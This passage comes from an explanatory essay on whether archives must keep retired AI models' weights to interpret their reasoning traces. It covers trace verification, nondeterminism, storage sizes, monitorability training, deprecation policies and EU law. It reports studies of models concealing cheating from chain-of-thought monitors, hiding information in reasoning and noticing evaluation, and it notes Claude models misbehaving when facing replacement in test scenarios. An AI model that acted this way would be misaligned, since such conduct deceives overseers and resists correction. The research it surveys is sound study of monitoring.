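Other results show no advantage for a model in judging itself. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on the same facts about how each behaves, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models given a record of their own past behaviour predicted themselves less well than Claude Sonnet 4 predicted them from the same record (correlations of 0.19 and 0.28). They also did no better with their own record than with another model's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier given only the input can match a model's reports about itself.

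Similarity may explain part of the conflict. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. If similarity is the reason, a close relative of the retired model might explain it nearly as well as it could explain itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, says the overall evidence for privileged access is mixed.

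These experiments concern behaviour and internal processing, so they are only indirect evidence about private vocabulary. The evidence on words is also mixed. Gemma's explanations of its new words reproduced most of the words' effect, but o3 could not explain "marinade". A reader should therefore check any definition the old model gives by substituting it into the trace.

### Testing whether the trace came from these weights

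The hospital reviewer's fifth question was whether the record is genuine. Customers who rent a model from a hosting company have a similar problem, because they can't see whether the host is running the model it advertises. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for this that relies on replay.

Their main method does need the random seed. Many servers pick a token by giving each candidate *i* a random number *g*ᵢ and choosing the one with the highest value of

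*s*ᵢ + *T* *g*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the model's raw score for the token and *T* is the temperature. The seed fixes all the values of *g*ᵢ. A verifier with the weights, the settings and the seed can therefore work out which token should have won at each position. In the experiments, the recorded token was the expected one more than 98% of the time. When a host secretly stored the weights at 4-bit precision to save memory, the test could detect this almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

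Ordinary archives rarely include the seed. A reader without it can compute the average of −log *p* over the trace, where *p* is the probability that the replay gives to each recorded token. A trace from another source should usually have a higher average. Karvonen and colleagues found that this test needs about five to ten times as many tokens to detect some faults, and that a dishonest host can defeat it by adjusting the temperature.

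Calculating each token's probability with the retired model's weights may also reveal tampering. For example, a sentence that a hospital administrator added to a trace in 2030 might stand out as a run of improbable tokens, though it might not if the administrator had the same model write it.

A developer can make later checks easier by storing fingerprints of the model's activations when it writes the trace. The software makes each fingerprint by multiplying the activations by a fixed random matrix, which reduces thousands of numbers to a handful. A verifier later replays the trace and compares the new fingerprints with the stored ones. This method doesn't require a seed. In the experiments, the fingerprints took up between about 0.1 and 30 bytes per token, depending on the model, the hardware and the accuracy required.

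Matching fingerprints show that the text and the activations belong together, but not that the model generated the text. Anyone with the weights could write a false trace by hand, run it through the model, and save fingerprints that match perfectly.

Forging a trace that passes the seeded test is harder, but a forger with the weights could still try thousands of seeds and keep whichever trace looked best. None of these methods shows when a trace was written. To prove the date, the hospital would need more conventional evidence, such as a copy or digital signature that it had deposited with an independent body in 2025.

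Karvonen and colleagues tested three fairly small models, and their main tests changed the precision, temperature, seed or sampling code but kept the same underlying model. Two unrelated models should be easier to tell apart than two copies of the same model that round differently, but successive versions that differ by a little extra training could be harder.

### Why two runs of the same model differ

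A reader who tries to check a trace by giving the model the same prompt often gets different text, even when the software always picks the most probable token.

Computers round the numbers in these calculations, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

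In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by sending Qwen3-235B the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The main cause was the number of requests that a server processes together. This number changes from moment to moment and affects how the chips group their additions. When the researchers fixed the grouping, all 1,000 replies were identical, but a test job slowed from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Results can still differ between chips and software versions,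 so the fix offers little help to someone whose hardware is decades newer.

Regeneration amplifies these small differences because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Once one run has produced "Queens" and another "New York City", each computes its next token from a different text. In a replay, the reader supplies the recorded token at every position, so even if the replay gives "Queens" a probability of 50.1% where the original run gave it 49.9%, the next calculation still uses "Queens".

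Suppose, based on the match rate in the DiFR experiments, that each token has an independent 98% chance of coming out as expected. A replay of 1,000 tokens would then show about 20 mismatches scattered through otherwise matching text. The chance of regenerating all 1,000 correctly would be 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. Resampling is also fairly safe, because it compares the results of many continuations and doesn't need any of them to match the original.

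Even replaying a trace through the model's weights doesn't exactly reproduce the original computation. The model generated the trace one token at a time, but a replay processes many tokens together, which can change the order in which numbers are added and so how the results are rounded. The problem can be worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights. The choice of weights can depend on other customers' requests being processed at the same time, which no archive will have.

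The software used to run the weights can also change the results. In the DiFR experiments, one legitimate implementation of a mixture-of-experts model differed from the reference version by about as much as a deliberate cut in precision did. A later reader would be wise to replay the trace on more than one system and ignore any finding that appears on only one.

### What to keep with the weights

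A later reader can do little with the weights alone, because the accuracy of a replay is limited by how closely its input matches what the model originally received.

| Item | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model code and settings | They specify how to combine the weights, layer by layer. |
| Tokenizer and token numbers | Software may split the same text into different tokens, which changes the activations. |
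| Complete input | This includes the developer's hidden instructions and the markers between speakers, as well as the user's question. |
| Tool results | An agent's next step depends on the replies to its commands, search results and files. |
| Fine-tuned additions | Small sets of extra weights can change how a model writes. |
| Record of shortened context | The model may have seen only part of the conversation, or a summary of it. |
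| Loop counts | With recurrent depth, the number of repeats affects every later activation. |
| Numerical precision | Weights stored with 4 bits behave differently from the same weights with 16. |
| Sampling settings and seed | Resampling needs the settings, and the stronger authenticity check needs both. |

Weights added by fine-tuning are easy to overlook. Fang and Marks taught their model its cipher by training a small set of extra weights with LoRA. For an 8,000 by 8,000 matrix, which has 64 million entries, the kind of addition they used has only 128,000, or 0.2% as many. A hospital might likewise have adapted a general model to its own records. An archivist who kept the general model but lost the added weights would have nearly all the numbers, but would replay the trace through a model that had not been trained to write that way.

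Shortened context is a particular problem with agents. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the software around the model may drop the oldest part or replace it with a summary. Suppose an agent fails to follow an instruction that was dropped from its context an hour earlier. If the archive contains the full transcript but no note of the cut, a replay will include the instruction, and it will look as if the agent still had it in context when it acted.

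Loop counts matter most if the model controls how many times it loops, because the count must then be recorded for each token instead of once as a single setting.

### How much space it takes

An archive would need about 2 terabytes (TB) to store a model with a trillion weights at 2 bytes each. If the model has 100 layers and each layer passes on 12,000 numbers per token, storing the activations at 2 bytes per number would take 100 × 12,000 × 2 bytes, or about 2.4 megabytes (MB), for each token.

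| Item | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Token numbers for a 10,000-token trace, at 4 bytes each | 40 kilobytes |
| Activation fingerprints for the trace | 1 to 300 kilobytes |
| Activations from one layer | 240 MB |
| Activations from all 100 layers | 24 gigabytes (GB) |
| The model's weights | 2 TB |

The activations for one trace take up 24 GB, so the activations for about 83 traces take up as much space as the weights. A hospital with a handful of disputed cases could therefore save space by keeping the activations instead, if the developer would supply them. A company with thousands of traces would do better to keep the weights and recompute activations when somebody needs them. The weights also take up less space than the activations for a single agent transcript of a million tokens, which come to 2.4 TB.

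If an archive keeps activations from only one layer, more than 8,000 traces would fit in the space the weights take up. One well-chosen layer is enough for some of the reading tools. The logit lens also needs the model's final matrix, which would be about 2.4 GB for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An activation oracle is far larger because it is a language model, usually built on a copy of the target model.

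Saved activations have an advantage over a replay because they are the original numbers, unaffected by later differences in hardware or software. But they record a single run. A reader who has only the activations can look for signs of a rejected ultrasound in the hospital trace, but can't change the blood test and see whether the model would have ordered the scan.

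## Whether keeping the weights is necessary

People who say that an archive must keep a retired model's weights so that others can interpret its traces rely, openly or not, on four premises:

1. Some traces hold content that no other reader can recover from the text.
2. Some of a reviewer's questions turn on that content.
3. The weights make it recoverable.
4. Nothing cheaper, recorded while the model was in service, would do as well.

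If all four premises are true, an archive without the weights lacks something a reviewer needs. But the meaning of "content" can shift between the first premise and the second. The private meaning of "watchers" is content in the usual sense, because it affects what the sentence means, and another reader may or may not work it out. Nobody could learn from the text whether the hospital's model would have ordered a scan after an abnormal blood test, because that information was never there. The argument fails if hidden messages support the first premise and questions about other circumstances support the second.

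### Whether a trace can be closed to other readers

The best theoretical support for the first premise comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They consider a monitor that reads a prompt *x* and a trace *z*, predicts the model's output, and then judges whether that output has some property, such as cheating on a test. The model itself follows the trace with various outputs according to its own probabilities, π. The monitor has only an estimate of these, *q*. The researchers define

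information gap = the average of *D*( π(· | *x*, *z*) ‖ *q*(· | *x*, *z*) )

where *D* is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the monitor is the generating model, *q* equals π and the gap is zero. No other reader can do better than that. The researchers say this explains a 2025 result by Stickland and Korbak, who found that a model trained to hide information in its reasoning was best monitored by itself.

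The gap may be small, though. Anwar and colleagues expect that most errors by monitors of current models come instead from what they call elicitation error, which is misjudging an output despite knowing exactly what it is. Running the original weights doesn't help a reviewer who can't decide whether a piece of code counts as cheating.

Other readers can also narrow the gap. Anwar and colleagues suggest training the monitor on prompts, traces and outputs from the model it monitors. An archive with thousands of complete files contains this data, so someone in 2050 could use it to adapt a reader model to a retired model's habits without that model's weights.

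The theory also concerns a slightly different task from a reviewer's. It measures how well a reader can predict the output, but the reviewer in 2045 already has the hospital model's advice against a scan on file and wants to know why the model gave it. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies to monitoring the process behind an output, or the model itself, rather than a property of the output.

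In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak pointed out that models already use words in idiosyncratic ways and said it is unclear how far this hampers monitoring. Nobody has measured how much this hinders readers. None of the studies of model-dependent meaning found a statement in an ordinary trace that only the generating model could understand, though such statements may exist.

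### Pepys and Dickens

Samuel Pepys's diary shows that a handwritten record can be deciphered without its writer. Pepys kept it in London from 1660 to 1669, mostly in a shorthand that Thomas Shelton had first published in 1626. He died in 1703, and his library, including the diary, went to Magdalene College, Cambridge. John Smith, a Cambridge student, transcribed the diary between 1819 and 1822. He had almost finished before he learned that Shelton's manual was in the same library.

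Smith succeeded because Pepys used a regular system for more than a million words. A sign that puzzled Smith on one page would usually turn up again on another, in a sentence where only one reading fitted. Pepys also wrote many names in ordinary letters and described events, such as the Great Fire of 1666, that other people had written about. He mixed Spanish, French and Italian words into some of the sexual passages, but a reader with dictionaries could work out most of them, much as a reader of an English trace could look up 正常.

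Charles Dickens's shorthand was harder to read. As a young reporter, he learned a system that Thomas Gurney had published in 1750, and over the years he changed it and added his own signs. Scholars had Gurney's manual but could not use it to read a shorthand letter that Dickens wrote on Tavistock House notepaper, which ended up in the Morgan Library in New York.

In late 2021, a research project called the Dickens Code published the letter and offered £300 for the best solution. By February 2022, volunteers had together read about 70% of it. Dickens had written it in 1859 to the editor of *The Times*, complaining that the newspaper had turned down an advertisement for his new magazine. The winner, Shane Baggs, worked in technical support in California.

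The volunteers had several advantages besides their number. Gurney's manual gave them the system Dickens had started from. Some of Dickens's other shorthand survives, including material from lessons he gave a young man named Arthur Stone, which is in effect a partial glossary in his own hand. Biographers had documented his business affairs in detail, so a reader who knew that he had just left the magazine *Household Words* could make sense of the letters "HW". Some signs still have no agreed reading, because a short letter offers few chances to test a guess.

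An archive of o3's traces is much like Dickens's shorthand. The underlying language is ordinary English, the model has altered part of it, and a reader can compare many examples. A hospital with one odd trace and no surrounding files is worse off than the volunteers who worked on the shorthand, because it has the equivalent of the Tavistock letter without the notes in the manual's margins, the lessons or the biography.

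The comparison with shorthand is imperfect because Pepys and Dickens expected to read their own notes, so nearly every sign stood for something. A garbled phrase in a trace may stand for nothing, and a determined decipherer could still find a meaning for it. Decipherment also has limits. Readers can learn from the Tavistock letter what Dickens complained about, but they would need other evidence to know whether he would have written it in a better mood.

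### Keeping the record or keeping the system

Archivists debated a similar question about word-processor files and databases in 1999. *Avoiding Technological Quicksand* (Rothenberg, 1999), by a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, argued for preserving the original software. A digital file is a string of ones and zeros that could represent text, sound, a picture or anything else. Copying the file onto new disks preserves the string but doesn't show how to interpret it. Rothenberg compared such a file to hieroglyphics before the discovery of the Rosetta Stone. He argued that people can generally make sense of it only by running the software that created it or closely related software.

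Rothenberg proposed that archives store the software along with the document and run it through an emulator, a program that makes a new computer behave like an old one. He didn't trust the usual alternative of converting files into a newer format every few years. Scholars who want to read Homer, he pointed out, go back to the earliest Greek text they can find rather than translating it through every language spoken since. He also wanted later readers to see what a document's first readers saw, including what those first readers couldn't infer from it.

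Much of this applies to traces, but it supports keeping the weights less than it first seems to. Rothenberg made an exception for simple, linear text, which he thought people could decipher with the methods of cryptography. A trace saved as text fits that exception. An archive that saved token numbers needs only the tokenizer to turn them into words. Nobody has to run the weights that produced a trace to display it.

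Three months later, Bearman replied in *Reality and Chimeras in the Preservation of Electronic Records* (1999) that Rothenberg was trying to preserve the wrong thing. In Bearman's example, an employer's personnel system, the records are the transactions that went in, such as a promotion, and the documents that came out, such as a paycheck. If an archivist saved the state of the database at one moment and got the system working again fifty years later, the archivist could produce documents that look like the ones the system might have issued, but would have no record of what it did issue. Bearman wanted archives to capture every input and output when it occurs, along with its context, and to convert the records to new formats before the old ones become unreadable.

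Bearman's distinction fits traces well. A developer that kept every model but no transcripts would have preserved very little about what those models did. For example, if a reviewer runs the hospital's old model in 2045, everything it writes is a new document. The record is the prompt, trace, advice and test results from 2025, and if the hospital didn't save them, the reviewer can't recover them from the weights.

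His reply is less convincing for questions about what a system would have done. Programmers write down the rules of a payroll system, so an auditor with those rules and an employee's details can work out, without running the software, what someone on a different salary would have received. Nobody has a written rule that fully describes when a language model recommends a scan. The weights are the only complete specification, and running them is the only general way to find out what the model would have done. Bearman himself made an exception for records that are executable code. If an inquiry is about the model itself, the weights are close to being the object under examination, as a defective device might be in a product-safety case.

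### Whether weights count as representation information

Most large digital archives now describe their work using the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model that space agencies developed. Its current edition is ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025). An OAIS archive first names its "designated community", the people for whom it has agreed to keep information understandable. It then considers what those people already know, which the standard calls their knowledge base.

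Anything else these people need to understand the record is representation information, and the archive has to keep it with the record. According to the Digital Preservation Coalition, this information can be documentation, metadata or software. If the hospital's trace contains 正常, doctors who can't read Chinese need a dictionary entry. A reader in 2050 may also need an explanation of a drug name or a blood-test unit that every doctor knew in 2025. ISO expects such changes in knowledge, so an archive may have to add explanations long after it has accepted a record.

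Software can count as representation information, so weights can too. Whether a particular trace needs them depends on the community and on what the archive has promised it. The 2025 edition introduced "preservation objectives" to make it easier to test whether a community can understand a record. One objective might be that a doctor in 2050 can list the reasons the model gave. The hospital could test this today by giving the file to doctors who have never used the model. Another might be that a researcher can find out how the model would have responded to a different blood test result. Documentation can meet that objective only if somebody has already run the model with that result.

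The standard also poses a problem for developers who keep the weights to themselves. As the Digital Preservation Coalition explains it, a community should be able to use a record without special resources that are not widely available, including named individuals. An archive that readers can understand only with help from a particular retired engineer does not meet this standard. Much the same is true if readers need to question a model and can do so only with its developer's permission. Even if the developer grants access generously, the record is not independently understandable.

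Weights also take a lot of work to interpret. A dictionary entry for 正常 gives an English reader the meaning directly, but a reader with the weights has to build an experiment, run it and interpret the results, and may get the meaning wrong.

### How much the weights would recover

Keeping the weights makes the missing content partly recoverable, since a reader can replay the trace and resample from it. The generating model predicts its own output better than other models do, but that doesn't mean it can reliably explain that output. For example, o3 could continue a sentence containing "marinade" well and still be unable to explain the word.

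Even perfect knowledge of a model's tendencies can leave a question about one run unanswered. Suppose the hospital's model advises against a scan 60% of the time when given the original file, and recommends one 70% of the time when the file shows an abnormal blood test instead. If the model advised against a scan in the archived run, these percentages aren't enough to determine whether an abnormal result would have changed its advice.

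The model recommends a scan in 40% of runs with the original file and in 70% with the altered one, so the change must switch at least 30% of all runs from "no scan" to "scan". It could switch as many as 60%, if every run that advised against a scan now recommended one and some of the others stopped recommending one. The run on file is among the 60% that advised against a scan, so the chance that the change would have switched it is between 50% (30/60) and 100% (60/60). More resampling would make the two original percentages more exact but would not narrow this range.

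The range is much narrower when the model is consistent. If it advises against a scan 97% of the time with the original file and recommends one 92% of the time with an abnormal result, the chance that the abnormal result would have changed its advice is between 92% and 95%. A recorded random seed could give a single answer, but that answer would depend partly on how the software turns random numbers into tokens. In a close case, the hospital might never learn what the model would have recommended for this patient, but it could still learn that the recommendation was close to a coin toss, which may matter more.

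### A glossary and a translation

The premise that no simpler measure would suffice is the easiest to dispute, because people could do a lot to keep traces readable before a model retires. The simplest step is to write a glossary of the model's unusual words and attach a plain-language version to important traces. Each glossary entry should include several examples of the word in context and the result of any substitution test. In the experiments with Gemma, ordinary English instructions reproduced most of the effect of the invented words, so a good glossary can capture much of what such words convey.

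The developer can also ask the model about its trace and save the replies. Guan, Wang and colleagues found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors did better when researchers asked the model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the reasoning the model wrote in response. Such replies are new evidence about the model and could be mistaken, so an archive should date them and store them separately from the original trace.

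Somebody has to notice a word before they can add it to a glossary. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found o3's use of "scoreboard" only after reading a great many traces. A word that looks normal to everyone in 2026 won't get an entry, so the archive has to keep the original text. A large collection of traces from the same model gives later readers a chance to find what the glossary missed.

Rothenberg liked emulation partly because archivists could check its accuracy in advance. The developer can also check a glossary in advance, while the model is still in service. It could give one reader model the traces alone and another the traces with the glossary, have both predict how the original model would continue, and compare the predictions with what the original does. If the glossary doesn't help, someone can rewrite it and test it again before the model is retired.

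### Stored results of resampling tests

Someone can also run the resampling tests before the model retires and keep the results. Suppose a patient's file contains 20 facts that might have influenced the advice. Changing one fact at a time and generating 100 continuations for each change produces 2,000 in total. At 2,000 tokens each and 4 bytes per token, they take up 16 megabytes. A model with a trillion weights needs 2 terabytes, which is enough space to store such tests for about 125,000 decisions.

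It is hard to know what to test. Reasons can work together, so removing either the normal blood test or the referral letter may change nothing, even though removing both does. Testing all 190 pairs among 20 facts would require another 19,000 continuations, and nobody will test all of the more than one million possible combinations. A reviewer in 2045 may also think of a fact that the hospital never considered, such as the patient's postcode.

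No one knows in advance which decisions will be disputed, so a hospital could test every decision above some level of risk, plus a random sample of the rest. When a developer gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model, the hospital could use that time to test any cases already in dispute. Those tests would protect a patient who complained in 2026, but not one who first learned of a missed tumor in 2035.

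Large archives contain some natural experiments, such as prescriptions for patients whose body weight had changed. These are weaker evidence than controlled experiments because the patients will also have differed in ways the files don't record, but the hospital can choose which comparisons to make after the dispute begins.

### Saved activations

For a few important decisions, the developer could save the activations as well. Researchers usually use the model's weights to build tools for interpreting activations, so an archive that keeps activations without weights should also keep the finished tools and their output for each decision. Even then, the activations cover only the original run and can't replace resampling.

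### Related models

Rothenberg allowed for software "closely related" to the original, and there are also models related to the retired ones. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack learned a lot by using GPT-5.6 Sol to read traces that were mostly HPIM's. A related model is good enough to work out vocabulary if it picked up the same habits in training, which a reader can check against the archive.

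Using a related model to predict what the original would have done is riskier. A reader can usually tell when a related program has opened a file correctly, because the result is a sensible document. A related model, though, will always produce a sensible continuation, even when the original would have produced a different one. The hospital could first test the related model on a few hundred old cases for which it has the retired model's advice. If the two agree on 95% of them, the related model gives useful evidence about the retired model's general behaviour. But the disputed case may well be among the other 5%, since unusual cases are more likely to end in disputes.

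The same warning applies to a reader model trained on the archive. It might learn to give the same advice as the original model for different reasons, and then respond differently from the original once the reviewer changes the file.

### Training models to write more informative traces

Developers could also reduce the need for the weights by training models to put more in their traces. Anwar, Bakker and their colleagues have proposed a way of doing this that needs no labels and no monitor. In Bakker and Anwar's version, the model writes *n* traces and outputs for the same problem. The reward for trace *z*ᵢ with output *o*ᵢ is

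*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) [ log π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − log( (1/*n*) Σₖ π(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ) ) ]

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. The first term is high if the model would probably give this output after this trace. The second is high if it would probably give the same output after any of the traces.

Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. The model gives that token a probability of 80% after the trace that originally preceded it and 20% after each of the other three, for an average of 35%. The reward is log(0.80/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability were 80% after all four, the reward would be zero, because the original trace would reveal nothing about the output that the others didn't.

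A model could earn this reward with a private code, as long as each trace led reliably to its own output. Bakker and Anwar therefore add a penalty if the model starts producing different outputs after a given trace than it did before this training. The penalty discourages the model from giving old words new meanings, but it does not correct private meanings the model already has. If "watchers" meant the grader at the start, the penalty would help preserve that meaning.

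Bakker and Anwar tested the method on GPT-OSS-120B after training it to write shorter traces. A language model scored the traces for coverage and legibility, and the researchers combined the two into a monitorability score from 0 to 4.

| Test | Score before shortening | Score after shortening | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
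| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

This brings the score on the science questions back up to about 3.66. Recovery was weaker elsewhere, possibly because the training problems were also science questions of this kind. The scores were high to begin with, and a present-day language model assigned them, so they only roughly indicate how much easier the traces would be for a reader in 2050.

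The gains in coverage were larger in the other paper, where Anwar and colleagues used the reward while training small models on tasks the models could pass by cheating. On programming problems, the traces of a model trained only to pass the visible tests were easy to read but left out nearly everything that mattered, scoring a perfect 4.0 for legibility but 0.81 for coverage. Adding a monitor's verdict to the reward raised coverage to 1.67, and adding the new term as well raised it to 2.60, while legibility stayed at 3.99.

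Training of this kind can change what a model does as well as what it writes. Bakker and Anwar began one experiment with a small Qwen model that cheated on 86.3% of programming problems and concealed it so well that a monitor reading the traces caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After their training, the monitor caught 37.4% of it, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions, but the model also cheated less often, on 26.6% of problems. Their training objective doesn't favour either what they call "revelation", in which a model keeps its behaviour and exposes its strategy, or "replacement", in which it switches to different reasoning and behaviour.

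An earlier draft by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues includes a test relevant to the "watchers might check" example. They trained Qwen3-32B with the reward, then gave it prompts, many containing clues that it was being tested. The share of traces that mentioned being evaluated rose from 11.8% to 28.1% in one setup, but fell to 7.2% in another that had a weaker penalty for changes in behaviour. The researchers could not tell whether the increase came from thoughts the model already had but didn't write down, or from a broader change in its behaviour.

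A developer that uses this method before release avoids part of the problem, because the archived traces will come from the same trained model that made the decisions. Readers should then need the weights less to interpret them. But the traces will still describe only what happened. Even when a trace makes "no scan" very predictable, it may omit a remark in the referral letter that also pushed the model toward that decision.

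### Which questions need the weights

Some reviewers will ask what caused a decision, or what would have changed it, and they will think of some of these questions only after the model has retired, when no stored test covers them. The weights are then the only source of direct experimental evidence, even if that evidence is sometimes a wide range of probabilities. This narrower argument for keeping the weights is stronger than the original one, which was that they are needed to recover messages from the text. There is little evidence that ordinary traces contain messages only the generating model can recover.

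The answers in the table apply to an archive that has the raw trace, the complete prompt and the output. "Substitutes" means the glossary, stored tests, saved activations, related models and other records described above.

| Reviewer's question | Text alone | Text with substitutes | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the model decide? | Usually enough | A glossary helps if the decision contains private terms | Not required |
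| 2. What reasons did it state? | Enough if the words have their ordinary meanings | Usually enough, especially with many traces from the same model | Not required, but useful for an odd word in a single surviving trace |
| 3. Which reasons were operative? | Not enough | Enough for factors that somebody tested before retirement | Required to test any others directly |
| 4. What would have happened otherwise? | Not enough | Enough for changes that somebody tested; similar cases give weaker evidence | Required to test any others directly, and the answer is a probability |
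| 5. Is the record genuine? | Not enough | Enough if an independent body holds a dated copy or signature from the time | Not required; they can help identify the model but can't prove the date |

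## Keeping weights usable for decades

If a reviewer in 2045 thinks of a new explanation for the hospital model's advice, testing it directly will require a working copy of the weights and an owner willing to run it. Someone will need to have maintained that copy for twenty years, probably while nobody was using it.

### What developers have promised

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, along with any it puts to significant internal use from then on (*Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, 2025). The promise lasts for at least the lifetime of the company.

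Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping model weights. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Some users value a particular old model. Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with newer ones. Most speculatively, models might have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement. Anthropic didn't mention archives or the need to read old records. The research reason comes closest, since resampling from an old trace is a kind of research.

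That may explain some of the gaps. The promise doesn't mention the software that runs the weights, although Anthropic presumably keeps it, because it wants to be able to make past models available again. The company could do that without keeping training checkpoints, which helped researchers see when o3's "watchers" changed meaning. It also wouldn't need the keys to customers' encrypted reasoning blocks, which can't be decrypted with the weights.

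Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use when it is deprecated, and to keep the transcripts with the weights. After a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, it wrote a standard procedure for these interviews. They mainly concern the model's preferences, but an interviewer could easily start a glossary by also asking the model to define its odd words. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes several people who think Claude models are more guarded with Anthropic's staff than with outsiders. Guardedness matters less for vocabulary, because a researcher can check a definition by substituting it for the word in old traces.

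Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the company kept the model available after its retirement to paying users of its website and to developers on request. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter because the model had expressed interest in sharing its reflections.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 for its character and popularity, and has not promised to do the same for other models. Opus 3 is an odd first choice for someone with old traces to interpret, because it had no separate reasoning mode. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave customers its full raw traces, but Anthropic lists it as retired. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* compares preserved models of this kind to discontinued products boxed up in a warehouse.

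OpenAI's public page on retirements doesn't mention whether the company keeps the weights. OpenAI defines "shutdown" as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard interface, and says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterwards. The page lists shutdown dates of 11 December 2026 for o3, the model with the best-documented private vocabulary, and 1 April 2027 for GPT-5.3-Codex, which mixed foreign words into its reasoning. Customers' fine-tuned versions shut down with their base models.

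When OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future", according to LatestLY, a news site. TIME reports that he later spoke of perhaps sharing GPT-4 as a "museum artifact". He was speaking about one model and set no terms for access. His mention of a hard drive also shouldn't be taken too literally as a storage plan, since a single drive may well fail to start after twenty years in storage.

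Retirement can also make a record misleading. From 1 December 2026, Google will redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to newer models, according to TecAdmin's developer guide *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). A hospital's software could keep requesting Gemini 2.5 Pro and receive answers from a newer model. If the hospital's archive stores only the name of the requested model, a later reader will attribute those answers to the wrong one.

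Mowshowitz wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. Some users have asked OpenAI for something similar. One of them, in the OpenAI forum post *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asks the company to publish a policy on what happens to weights and to set a minimum standard of documentation before any major model retires, including the model's known limitations and its results on tests of behaviour. Such documents would help a later reader even if the weights were lost.

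### What published weights change

A developer that publishes a model's weights no longer decides how long the model stays usable. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so a hospital that used either model could still run its own copy in 2045.

The hospital can also record exactly which weights it used by storing a hash with each trace. A hash is a short string, commonly 64 characters long, that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight almost certainly produces a different hash, so a reader who later finds a copy of the weights elsewhere can confirm that it is the right one. A model name such as "gpt-oss-120b" is much weaker evidence, because people publish altered versions under similar names.

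Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will keep a copy. Thousands of people may download a famous model, while a version fine-tuned by a hospital may exist only on that hospital's server. Replaying a trace also requires the weights of the model that generated it. Nobody can replay an o3 trace with gpt-oss-120b, and Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI kept the architecture, training data and methods of its most advanced models private.

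Some of GPT-4o's admirers want OpenAI to publish that model too. It left ChatGPT in February 2026, and the earliest version available to developers was due to shut down on 23 October. On 7 October, a user called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy for retired models and release GPT-4o's weights under a suitable licence. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), reports that BlueBeba isn't asking for the training data, the training methods or OpenAI's internal tools. If OpenAI released the weights, it would no longer need to serve the model itself.

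The difficulty with publishing a retired model's weights is that they reveal part of how it was made. Anyone with the weights and the code to run them can see the model's architecture and train another model on as many of its outputs as they like. BlueBeba complains that OpenAI considers GPT-4o outdated enough to retire but valuable enough to keep private forever. Both could be true if newer products still use the same techniques. Mowshowitz thinks trade secrets make it unreasonable to expect Anthropic to release its old weights. A developer also can't take a model back after publishing it, even if somebody later finds a dangerous use for it.

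### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has record-keeping rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, policing and medicine. Four of its articles are relevant to archives. A "provider" is a company that puts a system on the market, and a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it, such as a hospital.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it covers | Period |
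|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to log events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Technical documentation, quality-management records and approval documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| 19 | Provider | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Automatic logs under its control | At least six months |

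None of these articles mentions weights or reasoning traces. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. A regulator might decide that an agent's trace belongs in such a log, but a provider could argue that the time, input and output of each request are enough.

The periods are also short for the hospital's purposes. The hospital could delete the log six months after the model gave its advice, unless another law, such as one on medical records, required it to keep the log longer. The model might still be in service then. The ten-year period for documentation starts when the system is launched, so a provider that launched a system in 2028 could discard the documents in 2038, even if the system had given the disputed advice in 2037.

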